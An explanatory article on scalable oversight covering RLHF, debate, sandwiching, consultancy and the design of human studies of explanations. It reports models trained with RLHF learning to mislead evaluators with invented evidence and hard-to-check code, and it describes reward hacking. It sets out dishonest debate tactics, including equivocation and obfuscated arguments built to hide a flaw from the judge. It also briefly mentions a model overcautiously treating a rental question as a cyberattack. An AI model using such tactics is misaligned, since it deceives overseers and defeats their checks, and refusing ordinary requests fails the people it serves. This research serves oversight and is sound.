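# Scalable alignment explanations for language models: helping people check model reasoning

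## Why people need help checking a language model's reasoning

Language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of writing to predict text. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents, write software and prove theorems. The companies that build them shape their behaviour partly by asking people to judge what the models write, which works as long as those people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Often they can't, because the answer may depend on knowledge they lack or on more reasoning than anyone has time to follow.

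*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to keep supervision accurate when a model is more capable than its supervisor. One line of work tries to get models to explain, cite, critique and debate, so that a person who reads only a small part of the reasoning can still judge the answer correctly. An *explanation* is anything a model produces to help someone judge its answer, such as reasons, quotations, critiques, worked steps or debate arguments. An *explanation protocol* is the set of rules for who speaks, in what order, what the person sees and how researchers score the result. The *judge* is the person, or sometimes a weaker model, who sees the explanation and decides whether the answer is right.

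### How human judgements shape a model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. The procedure had three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
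2. The contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt. From rankings on 33,000 prompts, OpenAI trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

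The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

When human judgement defines a task, the only way to learn what counts as good is to ask people, as Ziegler and colleagues (2019) noted of an earlier version of the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. People don't have time to judge every answer a model produces during training, so the reward model, trained on their recorded choices, scores answers in their place.

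Suppose a rater compares two answers to a legal question. One is correct but hedged, and the other is fluent but wrong, citing a ruling that doesn't support it. The rater has only a few minutes, so they don't open the ruling, and they pick the fluent answer. The data now contain that preference, unmarked as a mistake. After many such choices, the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers with citations, and the third step of training makes the language model produce more of them. Training therefore penalizes only the errors that raters catch, and it reinforces missed errors that make an answer look better.

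In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can make a model misleading even when nobody intends it to. They distinguished between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and the score that training uses as a stand-in for that approval. Training increases the score, and if the score reflects the raters' blind spots, approval can also increase without answers becoming more correct.

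The researchers used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, hired through the freelance site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests.

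| Task and source of the training score | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

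Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. On the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for, and some programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but were still partly wrong. The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and the evaluators had limited time. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current systems or experts with more time, but the mechanism requires only that raters miss some errors.

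*Reward hacking* is when a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, compared it to a Go program that trains only against one weak opponent, learns moves that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving believes, though he hasn't been inside the companies recently, that they train on tasks with clearly verifiable results, such as proofs, and also have models critique the results of tasks that are harder to verify, then train against those critiques. He expects this method to break down eventually. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, similarly thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few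 generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligent one.

### Three failures and two halves of a plan

DeepMind's 2022 account of its Scalable Alignment Team, which Irving led, starts from the same method of training a model on internet text and then adjusting it with human judgements. The team named three ways this could go wrong.

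People are unreliable evaluators because they miss subtle factual errors, reason with biases or lack the context to evaluate a task. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains why asking people directly falls short. Quick answers tend to reflect gut judgement, including favouritism towards one's own group. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Some problems, such as designing the best transit system, require more computation than a person can do.

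The model's reasoning may also be hidden. DeepMind wanted to know why a system acts as it does, as well as what it does, because the reasons might reveal something the system's designers dislike, and because good reasoning is more likely to carry over to other situations.

The remaining worry is that even good reasoning can fail in a new situation. Irving gave 80,000 Hours the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022 that had learned to avoid racist statements while answering factual questions. When the team trained it to write poetry too, it readily wrote racist poems. Its good behaviour did not carry over to the new task, though this is not evidence about its reasoning. The interviewer objected that far more capable models would surely make the connection between the two tasks. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve with capability but thought it unwise to rely on that,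 having recently seen Anthropic's Claude Fable treat a question about a rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

DeepMind's response had two main parts. The first was to help people supervise models by giving them advice from peers, experts and the wider public, and by having models explain their behaviour, cite evidence and argue against themselves when they are wrong. The second was to make explanations match the model's actual reasoning, either by having the model reason openly or through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. The team added *red teaming*, a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, because the first two parts would still miss rare failures. Red teaming also depends on those parts, since someone has to judge what counts as a failure.

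Helping the supervisor is not enough on its own, because the help may be a rationalisation, in which the model reaches an answer one way and then justifies it another way. A judge could check every line of the justification, find no errors, and still learn nothing about what produced the answer. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people rationalise constantly. For example, a hiker who ducks under a branch remembers seeing it and then deciding to duck, when in fact reflexes fired in some order and the brain assembled the story later. Irving expects capable models to work partly this way too, guessing by heuristics and giving reasons when asked. If so, the second half of the plan is harder than it sounds, because there may be no tidy chain of reasons for an explanation to match. Tests of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the answer, try to measure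 this mismatch.

Even a complete and honest record of a model's reasoning would be too long for a supervisor to check, because it could run to terabytes after compression. Irving explained this difficulty in a 2022 interview with Filan, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, saying that the aim is for models to explain what they are doing "in a way that is checkable in a meaningful way". If a model reached its answer by analysing 100 terabytes of data, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 100,000 years to read that much plain text. The model has to show the person the part of its reasoning about the data that matters most to whether the person will agree. The research task is to find protocols that pick out that part, so that someone who sees only a little text has good reason to trust the conclusion.

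Many safety researchers ask whether a model will take part in an explanation game at all, or ignore its rules and deceive everyone. Irving acknowledged that his own work instead assumed developers can get models roughly to try, and asked how to make the game tolerate human mistakes. The two problems overlap somewhat. DeepMind expected that giving supervisors better help would itself make explanations match the model's reasoning more closely, since it would reveal more of the relevant considerations. Even so, a protocol that works well with cooperative models could be worthless with a model that ignores the rules.

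Doing this work at all may also be risky, because a method that draws powerful behaviour out of a weak human signal makes AI systems more capable, and so may hasten the dangers it is meant to reduce. When Filan raised this objection, Irving accepted that the risk was real, but argued that people need to keep some understanding of what stronger models are doing and why. He said that getting models to explain themselves honestly will not provide that understanding without a way to handle complicated reasons.

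### Debate

DeepMind's example of how to help the supervisor was debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed four years earlier. Two AI agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each agent benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. Developers would use these wins and losses to train the agents. After training, a model can give its opening answer without a debate.

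"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating before a judge who asks, "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no good answer to that, Bob wins. The judge might have felt certain after the second or third statement, so the verdict would have depended on where the debate stopped. The debate should therefore run until one agent doubts that anything further would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

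The exchange leaves out nearly everything relevant to choosing a holiday. Irving and Askell sketched some of the missing arguments as a tree, with branches for jet lag, cost and heat. In one branch, Alice objects that Bali is far too hot, and her opponent replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Alice then says that Alaska is pleasant in summer, but loses when her opponent points out that it is January. The full reason for preferring Bali is the whole tree, which no judge has time to read. But if Alice is a strong debater, she chose the passport argument because it gave her the best chance of winning, so its failure is evidence that the others would have failed too. This evidence is weaker if debaters are poor at predicting which arguments will win.

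Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. Irving and Askell turned this into a testable hypothesis that optimal play, giving the argument most convincing to a human, results in true and useful answers. The most convincing argument is not guaranteed to be true. People can often follow reasoning they could not have produced, which helps the honest debater, whose claims should be more consistent when the judge checks them. But a judge who enjoys having a prejudice confirmed will favour whichever side confirms it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves the judgements of people above some threshold of ability and worsens those of people below it, though they offered this only as an intuition. Researchers have since looked for the threshold in experiments with human debaters, and have proved results about what a limited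 judge can verify when both sides play perfectly.

In the 2018 design, the judge stayed silent until the end. By 2022 Irving thought this was a mistake because people need to ask questions and say what they currently believe in case they have misunderstood. Filan worried that a debater could use knowledge of the judge's thinking to manipulate them. Irving replied that a protocol is not very safe if its safety depends on a malicious debater understanding people badly. Four years later Irving still saw no oversight method that definitely works at scale, and told 80,000 Hours that models' adversarial exchanges break down after a few turns, while human debaters can continue for hours.

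### Knowing that an answer is right and understanding why

A debate can give the judge the right answer but very little understanding of it. The traveller books a trip to Bali knowing only one fact about passports. Someone new to Go can count the score at the end of a professional game to see who won without understanding why any of the moves were good. This may be enough for training a model, because the reward depends only on the verdict, but other uses of the answer require more understanding.

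In 2026, the 99-member programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, rewrote the rules for the 2027 edition. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee said AI tools had made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". Such authors might be unable to answer basic questions about their own results. The committee also feared a flood of papers. The two previous editions had drawn about 800 submissions each, and STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665.

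Authors may still use AI, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires them to disclose any substantial use. It also limits each person to five submissions and asks for a video explaining every paper. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and a listed author must present it and should be visible on screen. AI can help with the slides or the editing but cannot give the talk, which should reflect the authors' own understanding.

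It is less clear how much weight the talk carries. The committee's explanation of the policies describes the paper as the main thing under evaluation. Under the video instructions, reviewers need not watch the recording, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, whatever the paper's technical merits. A paper with a correct and important proof could therefore be rejected because no author can explain it.

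The STOC committee is using explanations to learn about the explainer, whereas oversight researchers want to use them to find out whether the answer is right. Doing well on one test is weak evidence of doing well on the other. The models that Wen and colleagues trained, for example, became more persuasive without becoming more correct. STOC's instructions separate the two uses by requiring the paper to include every argument a reviewer needs to check the result. The video may not introduce new claims, correct an error or supply a missing proof.

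## How human studies of explanations are designed

Researchers want explanation protocols for questions the judge cannot answer, but they can score a protocol only on questions with known answers. Studies usually give such questions to people who don't know the answers and have a better-informed model provide explanations. However, a useless protocol can look good if the judges know too much, and judges can score well by always agreeing with the model if it is nearly always right.

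### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting the experts or their writing, and the experts grade the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature.

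*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes this as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust their methods until they believe the model's answers are reliable. In the outer loop, the experts check whether the answers are reliable, and the researchers improve the protocol and try again. The aim is a protocol that works on the first attempt, because experts won't be able to run the outer loop once models outperform them.

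Bowman's team at Anthropic was the first to try sandwiching, in a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task was MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other was QuALITY, which has reading questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter assistant, then a different 100 alone.

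| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result, and much higher than people alone. Today's models are far stronger, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design's problems are still relevant.

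The researchers showed participants the correct answer after every question, which let them learn which tactics worked. A real supervisor would not have this feedback, though it seems to have mattered little here, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves. The researchers also excluded one person from each group of five. Without any help, these two had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, well above the model. Sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, which is a reason to exclude them, but the team acknowledged that doing so makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless. Participants were also overconfident, as their combined vote was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY when it carried the maximum confidence of 99%.

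### Creating a capability gap

The *capability gap* is the difference in knowledge or skill between explainer and judge. Researchers often have to create it artificially, for example by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters could read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. General knowledge was little help because the stories were fiction, and in 91% of debates, judges began by giving each of the two answers a probability between 45% and 55%. Hiding the story created a clear gap in access but not in ability, since the judge could have understood it. The judge also knew that every highlighted quotation was genuine, whereas evidence in real disputes is rarely that certain.

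Asking judges about subjects they never studied is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked lay people about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Because people can look up answers on the web, the team wrote new questions or reworded existing ones so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine.

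Studies with time limits, like those by Bowman's team and by Wen and colleagues, cost less to run. The limits are fairly realistic, since real raters are short of time too, but the results may not hold for people who have more time.

Researchers can also use a model that is better than the judges. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) used GPT-5-mini, which beat unaided people by about 19 points on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. This requires no artificial handicap, but it does require questions that the model still gets wrong and whose answers are beyond dispute. Such questions are becoming hard to find. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026), a study with 416 raters, reviewed more than forty candidate benchmarks, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that models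 already scored too well on it.

### What to compare a protocol with

The simplest comparison is with people who get no help. If they do just as well, the explanation added nothing.

Comparing judges who see a debate with judges who get no help doesn't show whether the *second* debater matters, because a single adviser might have helped as much. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced *consultancy*, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer and the judge may ask questions. The consultant argued for the correct answer half the time and could write twice as much per round as a single debater, so that judges in both conditions had the same amount to read. Michael and colleagues described consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because the judge hears from only one expert, who may be arguing for a wrong answer, and nobody points out the flaws.

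In ordinary consultancy, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Real models are right more often than that, and people who use them know it. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for whichever answer it favours, so a judge who always agrees scores exactly as well as the model does, which is a much harder baseline to beat. Suppose the model alone is right 75% of the time, and a new protocol raises judges' accuracy to 70%, from 60% with ordinary consultancy. The judges would still have done better to accept the model's answers without reading anything.

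Fair comparisons also require similar groups. Michael's team began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, so the two conditions did not run at the same time throughout. Shi's team could not confirm from its records that it had assigned raters to conditions at random.

### Beliefs, pay and the number of raters

If judges state their beliefs before they see an explanation, researchers can tell which way it moved them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used this method in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* to study people with strong opinions. They surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. Before and after hearing from the AI, judges said whether each claim was true and how confident they were.

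Asking for a probability rather than a yes or no makes it possible to reward honest doubt. Michael's judges earned a flat hourly wage, but competed on a leaderboard with the score

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives the correct answer 50% scores −1, one who gives it 90% scores about −0.15, and one who gives it 1% scores about −6.6. Under this rule, judges get the best average score by reporting what they really believe. The penalty for continuing protects the capability gap, because debaters could reveal up to 1.8% of the story in each round and would eventually have quoted all of it.

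It is less clear whether paying people for accuracy helps. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper by Recchia's team, reports that everyone in the main experiment received $17.50 per completed question, and that a second wave of participants also received $15 for each correct answer. People in the control group scored 74% in both waves. The waves differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the bonus made no difference.

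Researchers must then decide how many questions each person answers. Training a few people thoroughly and giving them many questions produces practised judges, but the results depend on the habits of those few. People may also learn something from one question that helps them answer another. Michael's 19 participants could each judge only one question per story, because quotations from one debate might have revealed the answer to the next question.

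Adding people does not make up for having too few questions. Recchia and colleagues estimated that the spread between questions was about three times the spread between participants, measured in the log odds given to the correct answer. Their model was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions, so their findings about how people handle its mistakes rest on those 12.

Studies can also have several people answer each question and take the majority answer. If each person is right 60% of the time on two-option questions, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three will be right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. The groups being compared therefore need the same number of answers per question. On one dataset, Shi's team at first had about seven unassisted answers per question and about three assisted ones, which made the AI assistance look harmful when it wasn't.

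### Recruitment and data quality

Michael's team recruited mostly from New York University's debating society. Most other researchers hire online, where it is harder to know who is doing the work or how carefully. For a preliminary experiment on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, Recchia's team required a 97% approval rate from earlier studies and replaced anyone who averaged under two minutes per question or failed more than three comprehension checks. For the main experiment, it hired Upwork freelancers who had already done a small version of the task well, and had them record their screens. Even so, at least one participant passed the work on to somebody else, which the rules allowed.

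Participants may also use AI without saying so. This is a problem for any survey, but especially for a study of AI help, because some people in the unassisted group may in fact have had help from a chatbot. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly against 712,930 submissions to studies. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions. About 68% of the workers had used it on a study at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

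The 1% figure is reassuring for online research as a whole, but oversight studies probably face a higher rate. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more likely in longer and better-paid tasks, and studies of explanations tend to be both. They could see only ChatGPT use, while about three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. Existing safeguards would catch little of this. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended answers, but about half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the formats that oversight studies mostly use. Researchers also paid for nearly all of the affected work, including all 60 submissions where the instructions had visibly banned AI and a payment decision was on record.

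Some errors come from the researchers' own software. On one of Shi's datasets, a program that read the answers discarded 26% of unassisted raters' answers because of how the raters had typed them, but almost none from one of the assisted groups. This difference accounted for most of that assisted group's apparent advantage.

### The error correction rate

Even with careful recruitment and a fair comparison, average accuracy can hide what an overseer most needs to know, which is whether people catch the model's mistakes. The *error correction rate* is how often the human is right on the items where the model is wrong. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, it is Pr(*H* = 1 | *A* = 0), where *H* and *A* equal 1 when the human and the AI, respectively, are right. If the model's accuracy is *a*, then

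human accuracy = *a* × (human accuracy where the model is right) + (1 − *a*) × (error correction rate)

The last term matters less as the model gets better. If a model is right 95% of the time, the error correction rate could drop from 60% to zero and average accuracy would fall by only three points. If people agreed slightly more often with the model's correct answers, that would make up for the loss.

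Suppose a rater answers 100 two-option questions. The rater knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60, getting half of the guesses right, for a score of 70. The model is also right on 70% of the questions, both those the rater knows and those the rater doesn't. The rater now answers the questions they know and copies the model's answers on the rest.

| Questions | Number | Right when guessing | Right when copying the model |
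|---|---|---|---|
| Rater knows, model right | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Rater knows, model wrong | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Rater doesn't know, model right | 42 | 21 | 42 |
| Rater doesn't know, model wrong | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **82** |

The team of rater and model scores 82%, twelve points better than either alone. This gain doesn't show that the rater has learned to supervise the model, because the rater caught none of the model's mistakes on questions the rater didn't know. The error correction rate fell from 70% (21 of 30) to 40% (12 of 30), and all 12 corrections came from knowledge the rater already had. On harder questions, where the rater knows almost nothing, the same rule would give the team the model's own accuracy and an error correction rate close to zero.

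Researchers need to report accuracy separately for items the model gets right and items it gets wrong, because a high error correction rate is not enough by itself. On two-option questions, someone who always contradicts the model will correct all of its errors but get every other question wrong.

In the consultancy sessions run by Rahman and colleagues, judges' average accuracy barely moved, from 61% before the consultant spoke to 60% afterwards, because two large effects cancelled out. When their counts are pooled by whether the consultant was right, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% with a correct consultant and fell from 61% to 37% with an incorrect one. Xu and colleagues gave lay raters the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. The raters' accuracy improved by 17 points where the AI was right and by five points, which was not statistically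 significant, where it was wrong.

### Rechecking the early success

Recchia and colleagues suspected that Bowman's participants had followed something like the copying rule, so they checked the transcripts. On MMLU, longer conversations tended to end in worse answers, the opposite of what might be expected if people were questioning the model until they found its mistakes. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.

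This fits the copying rule but doesn't prove it, because people also talk longer about questions they find hard. A rough calculation suggests that the rule could explain much of the improvement. Unaided participants scored 57% on four-option questions. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 43%. If they had instead copied the model on the questions they didn't know, and it was right 57% of the time, they would have scored about 76%. They actually scored 75%. The match is this close partly by luck, since the model was probably less accurate on the questions people didn't know.

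On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Few participants could have known the answers without reading the story, so they had less opportunity to use the rule. Bowman's participants also reported asking the model for quotations and looking them up in the text, which allowed them to check its claims. The reanalysis therefore weakens the MMLU result more than the QuALITY one.

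Recchia's team then ran the preliminary experiment, using two-option questions that lay people would find hard. Each of the 192 participants discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first saw the model's arguments for both answers. Participants who saw the arguments finished with 73% accuracy and those who didn't with 69%, compared with 75% for the model alone. Only the group that had not seen the arguments did statistically significantly worse than the model.

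Participants answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions where the model's original answer was wrong. This is an error correction rate of 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's statements or worked out the answer from information it gave. Those 40 corrections are real oversight, but this kind of checking would not work on a model whose mistakes were consistent with one another.

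In the main experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave their initial view, read an answer from GPT-4, gave their view again, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

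The guidance did not help. People scored 73% with it and 74% without it. Agreeing with GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%. The guided group did slightly but significantly worse in the first wave, but this difference was gone in the second. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The guidance was also mediocre, as experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

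Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Participants' notes support this explanation, as several people wrote that they had concluded the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction in 20 minutes is weak evidence that an answer is right when the reader doesn't know the field.

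Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people in the main experiment, and the best two, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106. These ten are weak evidence because the group was small and not randomly assigned. But the scores of the 106 clustered tightly just below the model's own score, as one would expect if most of them usually deferred to the model.

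These were simple protocols with lay judges, and Recchia and colleagues say the results are weak evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. They knew of no published experiment in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant, and they recommend open consultancy as a standard comparison. They also suggest that some studies should show judges the model's answer before the protocol begins, because in practice a supervisor will often know it or be able to guess it.

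## Debate experiments with people in place of models

In 2019 no AI system could hold a real debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people play the two debaters, with another person as judge. Researchers would not have to wait for better models to start studying whether a judge can tell which of two well-informed speakers is lying, because that is partly a question about people. This is a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a person secretly stands in for a machine, except that here everyone would know the debaters were people.

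Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. If researchers pick debaters at random, honest ones may win only because the others have never practised lying. Researchers would have to train the debaters and let them compete before measuring how well judges do.

### Strong judges, weak judges and early trials

Irving and Askell thought of debate as an amplifier. Some judges can check a fact but don't know where to look, and an honest debater can point them to it. Others hold a bias but drop it when someone exposes it. Debate should improve the verdicts of both, but worsen those of a judge who only wants a prejudice confirmed. Irving and Askell therefore suspected that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. They warned that the zone around this threshold might be wide, or that the threshold might vary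 so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it.

They did not know which side of the threshold most people fall on. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters in Philip Tetlock's studies, who predicted world events better than many professionals and improved with practice and in teams.

Besides a right answer hidden from the judge, a suitable question needs a plausible false answer and something the judge can check. A coin flip that only the debaters saw is unsuitable because the judge has nothing to check. Irving and Askell also wanted to avoid "tells", or signs that someone is lying. They built a game in which two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, one real pixel from each debater. The honest player usually won.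 But a judge could spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to list details of the picture, because people take longer to invent details than to describe what they see. An AI might not have this difficulty, so Irving and Askell put little weight on the honest players' wins.

The researchers also tried debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge misunderstood the question and chose the dishonest expert. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In a later debate the judge could interrupt with questions, and everyone who judged it got the answer right. A couple of informal debates are weak evidence, but they gave the researchers a reason to let judges speak.

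### Physics problems and a growing rulebook

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to pursue this programme, and Barnes worked on it with Paul Christiano and others in 2019 and 2020. They used short, counterintuitive problems, largely from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same. Barnes described the set-up to AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. The judges were online workers who knew little physics, while the debaters knew more and had thought about the problems. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one.

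Some early judges paid too little attention, so the team introduced a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, which kept out people who might solve the problem themselves.

The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team therefore stopped trying to collect verdicts in bulk and began testing the rules mostly on themselves. They played a debate, looked for tricks that helped the dishonest side, and changed the rules to block them. Barnes and Christiano listed the problems and fixes in *Debate update*.

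| What the dishonest debater could do | Rule the team added |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer attention away from weak points | Both sides state claims and objections, and the next round deals with only one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that together suggest the wrong answer | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
| Change the meaning of a word between rounds | Cross-examination |
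| Return to the same side issue for ever | A debater must give up a little of their score to choose what comes next |
| Claim too much certainty | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |

The payment rule relies on the debaters knowing things the judge doesn't. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson can only guess which accusation to pursue, but the physicists know which one is worth pursuing. An honest debater can spend points several times to reach the opponent's mistake, because exposing it wins those points back. A dishonest debater who keeps spending points to examine a sound argument loses them, because there is no mistake to find.

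Cross-examination came out of debates like the one about the ice. A dishonest debater argued that "the iceberg" displaces more water once its air escapes, so the tub overflows. The first claim is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice. But the overflow follows only if it means the ice and the air together, and their displacement doesn't increase. The debater could wait to see which step the opponent attacked and then choose the convenient meaning. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from the moment it used the phrase, before it knew which step would be attacked. If the copy commits to one meaning, the opponent knows which step to attack, and if its answers vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

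Researchers can't copy a person as they can a model, so the rules for human debaters approximated a copy. Players could go back and replay the debate from the disputed word, or a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could answer.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The cycle of finding and fixing problems ended with the *obfuscated argument*, a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate. Barnes found one while arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from pipes. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, and Barnes, as the honest debater, was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

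Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime, but finding its factors may be extremely hard. Suppose the dishonest debater says the number is prime and supports this with two claims, that it has no factor below some value *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which, and so has to guess which to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides the challenged range in two and makes the same claims about its halves. After ten rounds the debate has reached one of about a thousand possible ranges, at most two of which contain a factor. The judge will almost certainly see the dishonest debater make a true statement and the honest one fail to refute it.

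This example alone didn't worry Barnes and Christiano, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that failing to find a factor is poor evidence that none exists. But they also gave a general recipe. To defend a false answer *F*, a debater picks a related claim *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is false, the first statement is false, and if *A* is true, the inference to *F* must be bad. The debater can defend each statement in the same way with a new claim, which gives four steps, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and someone who checks one at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding the false one.

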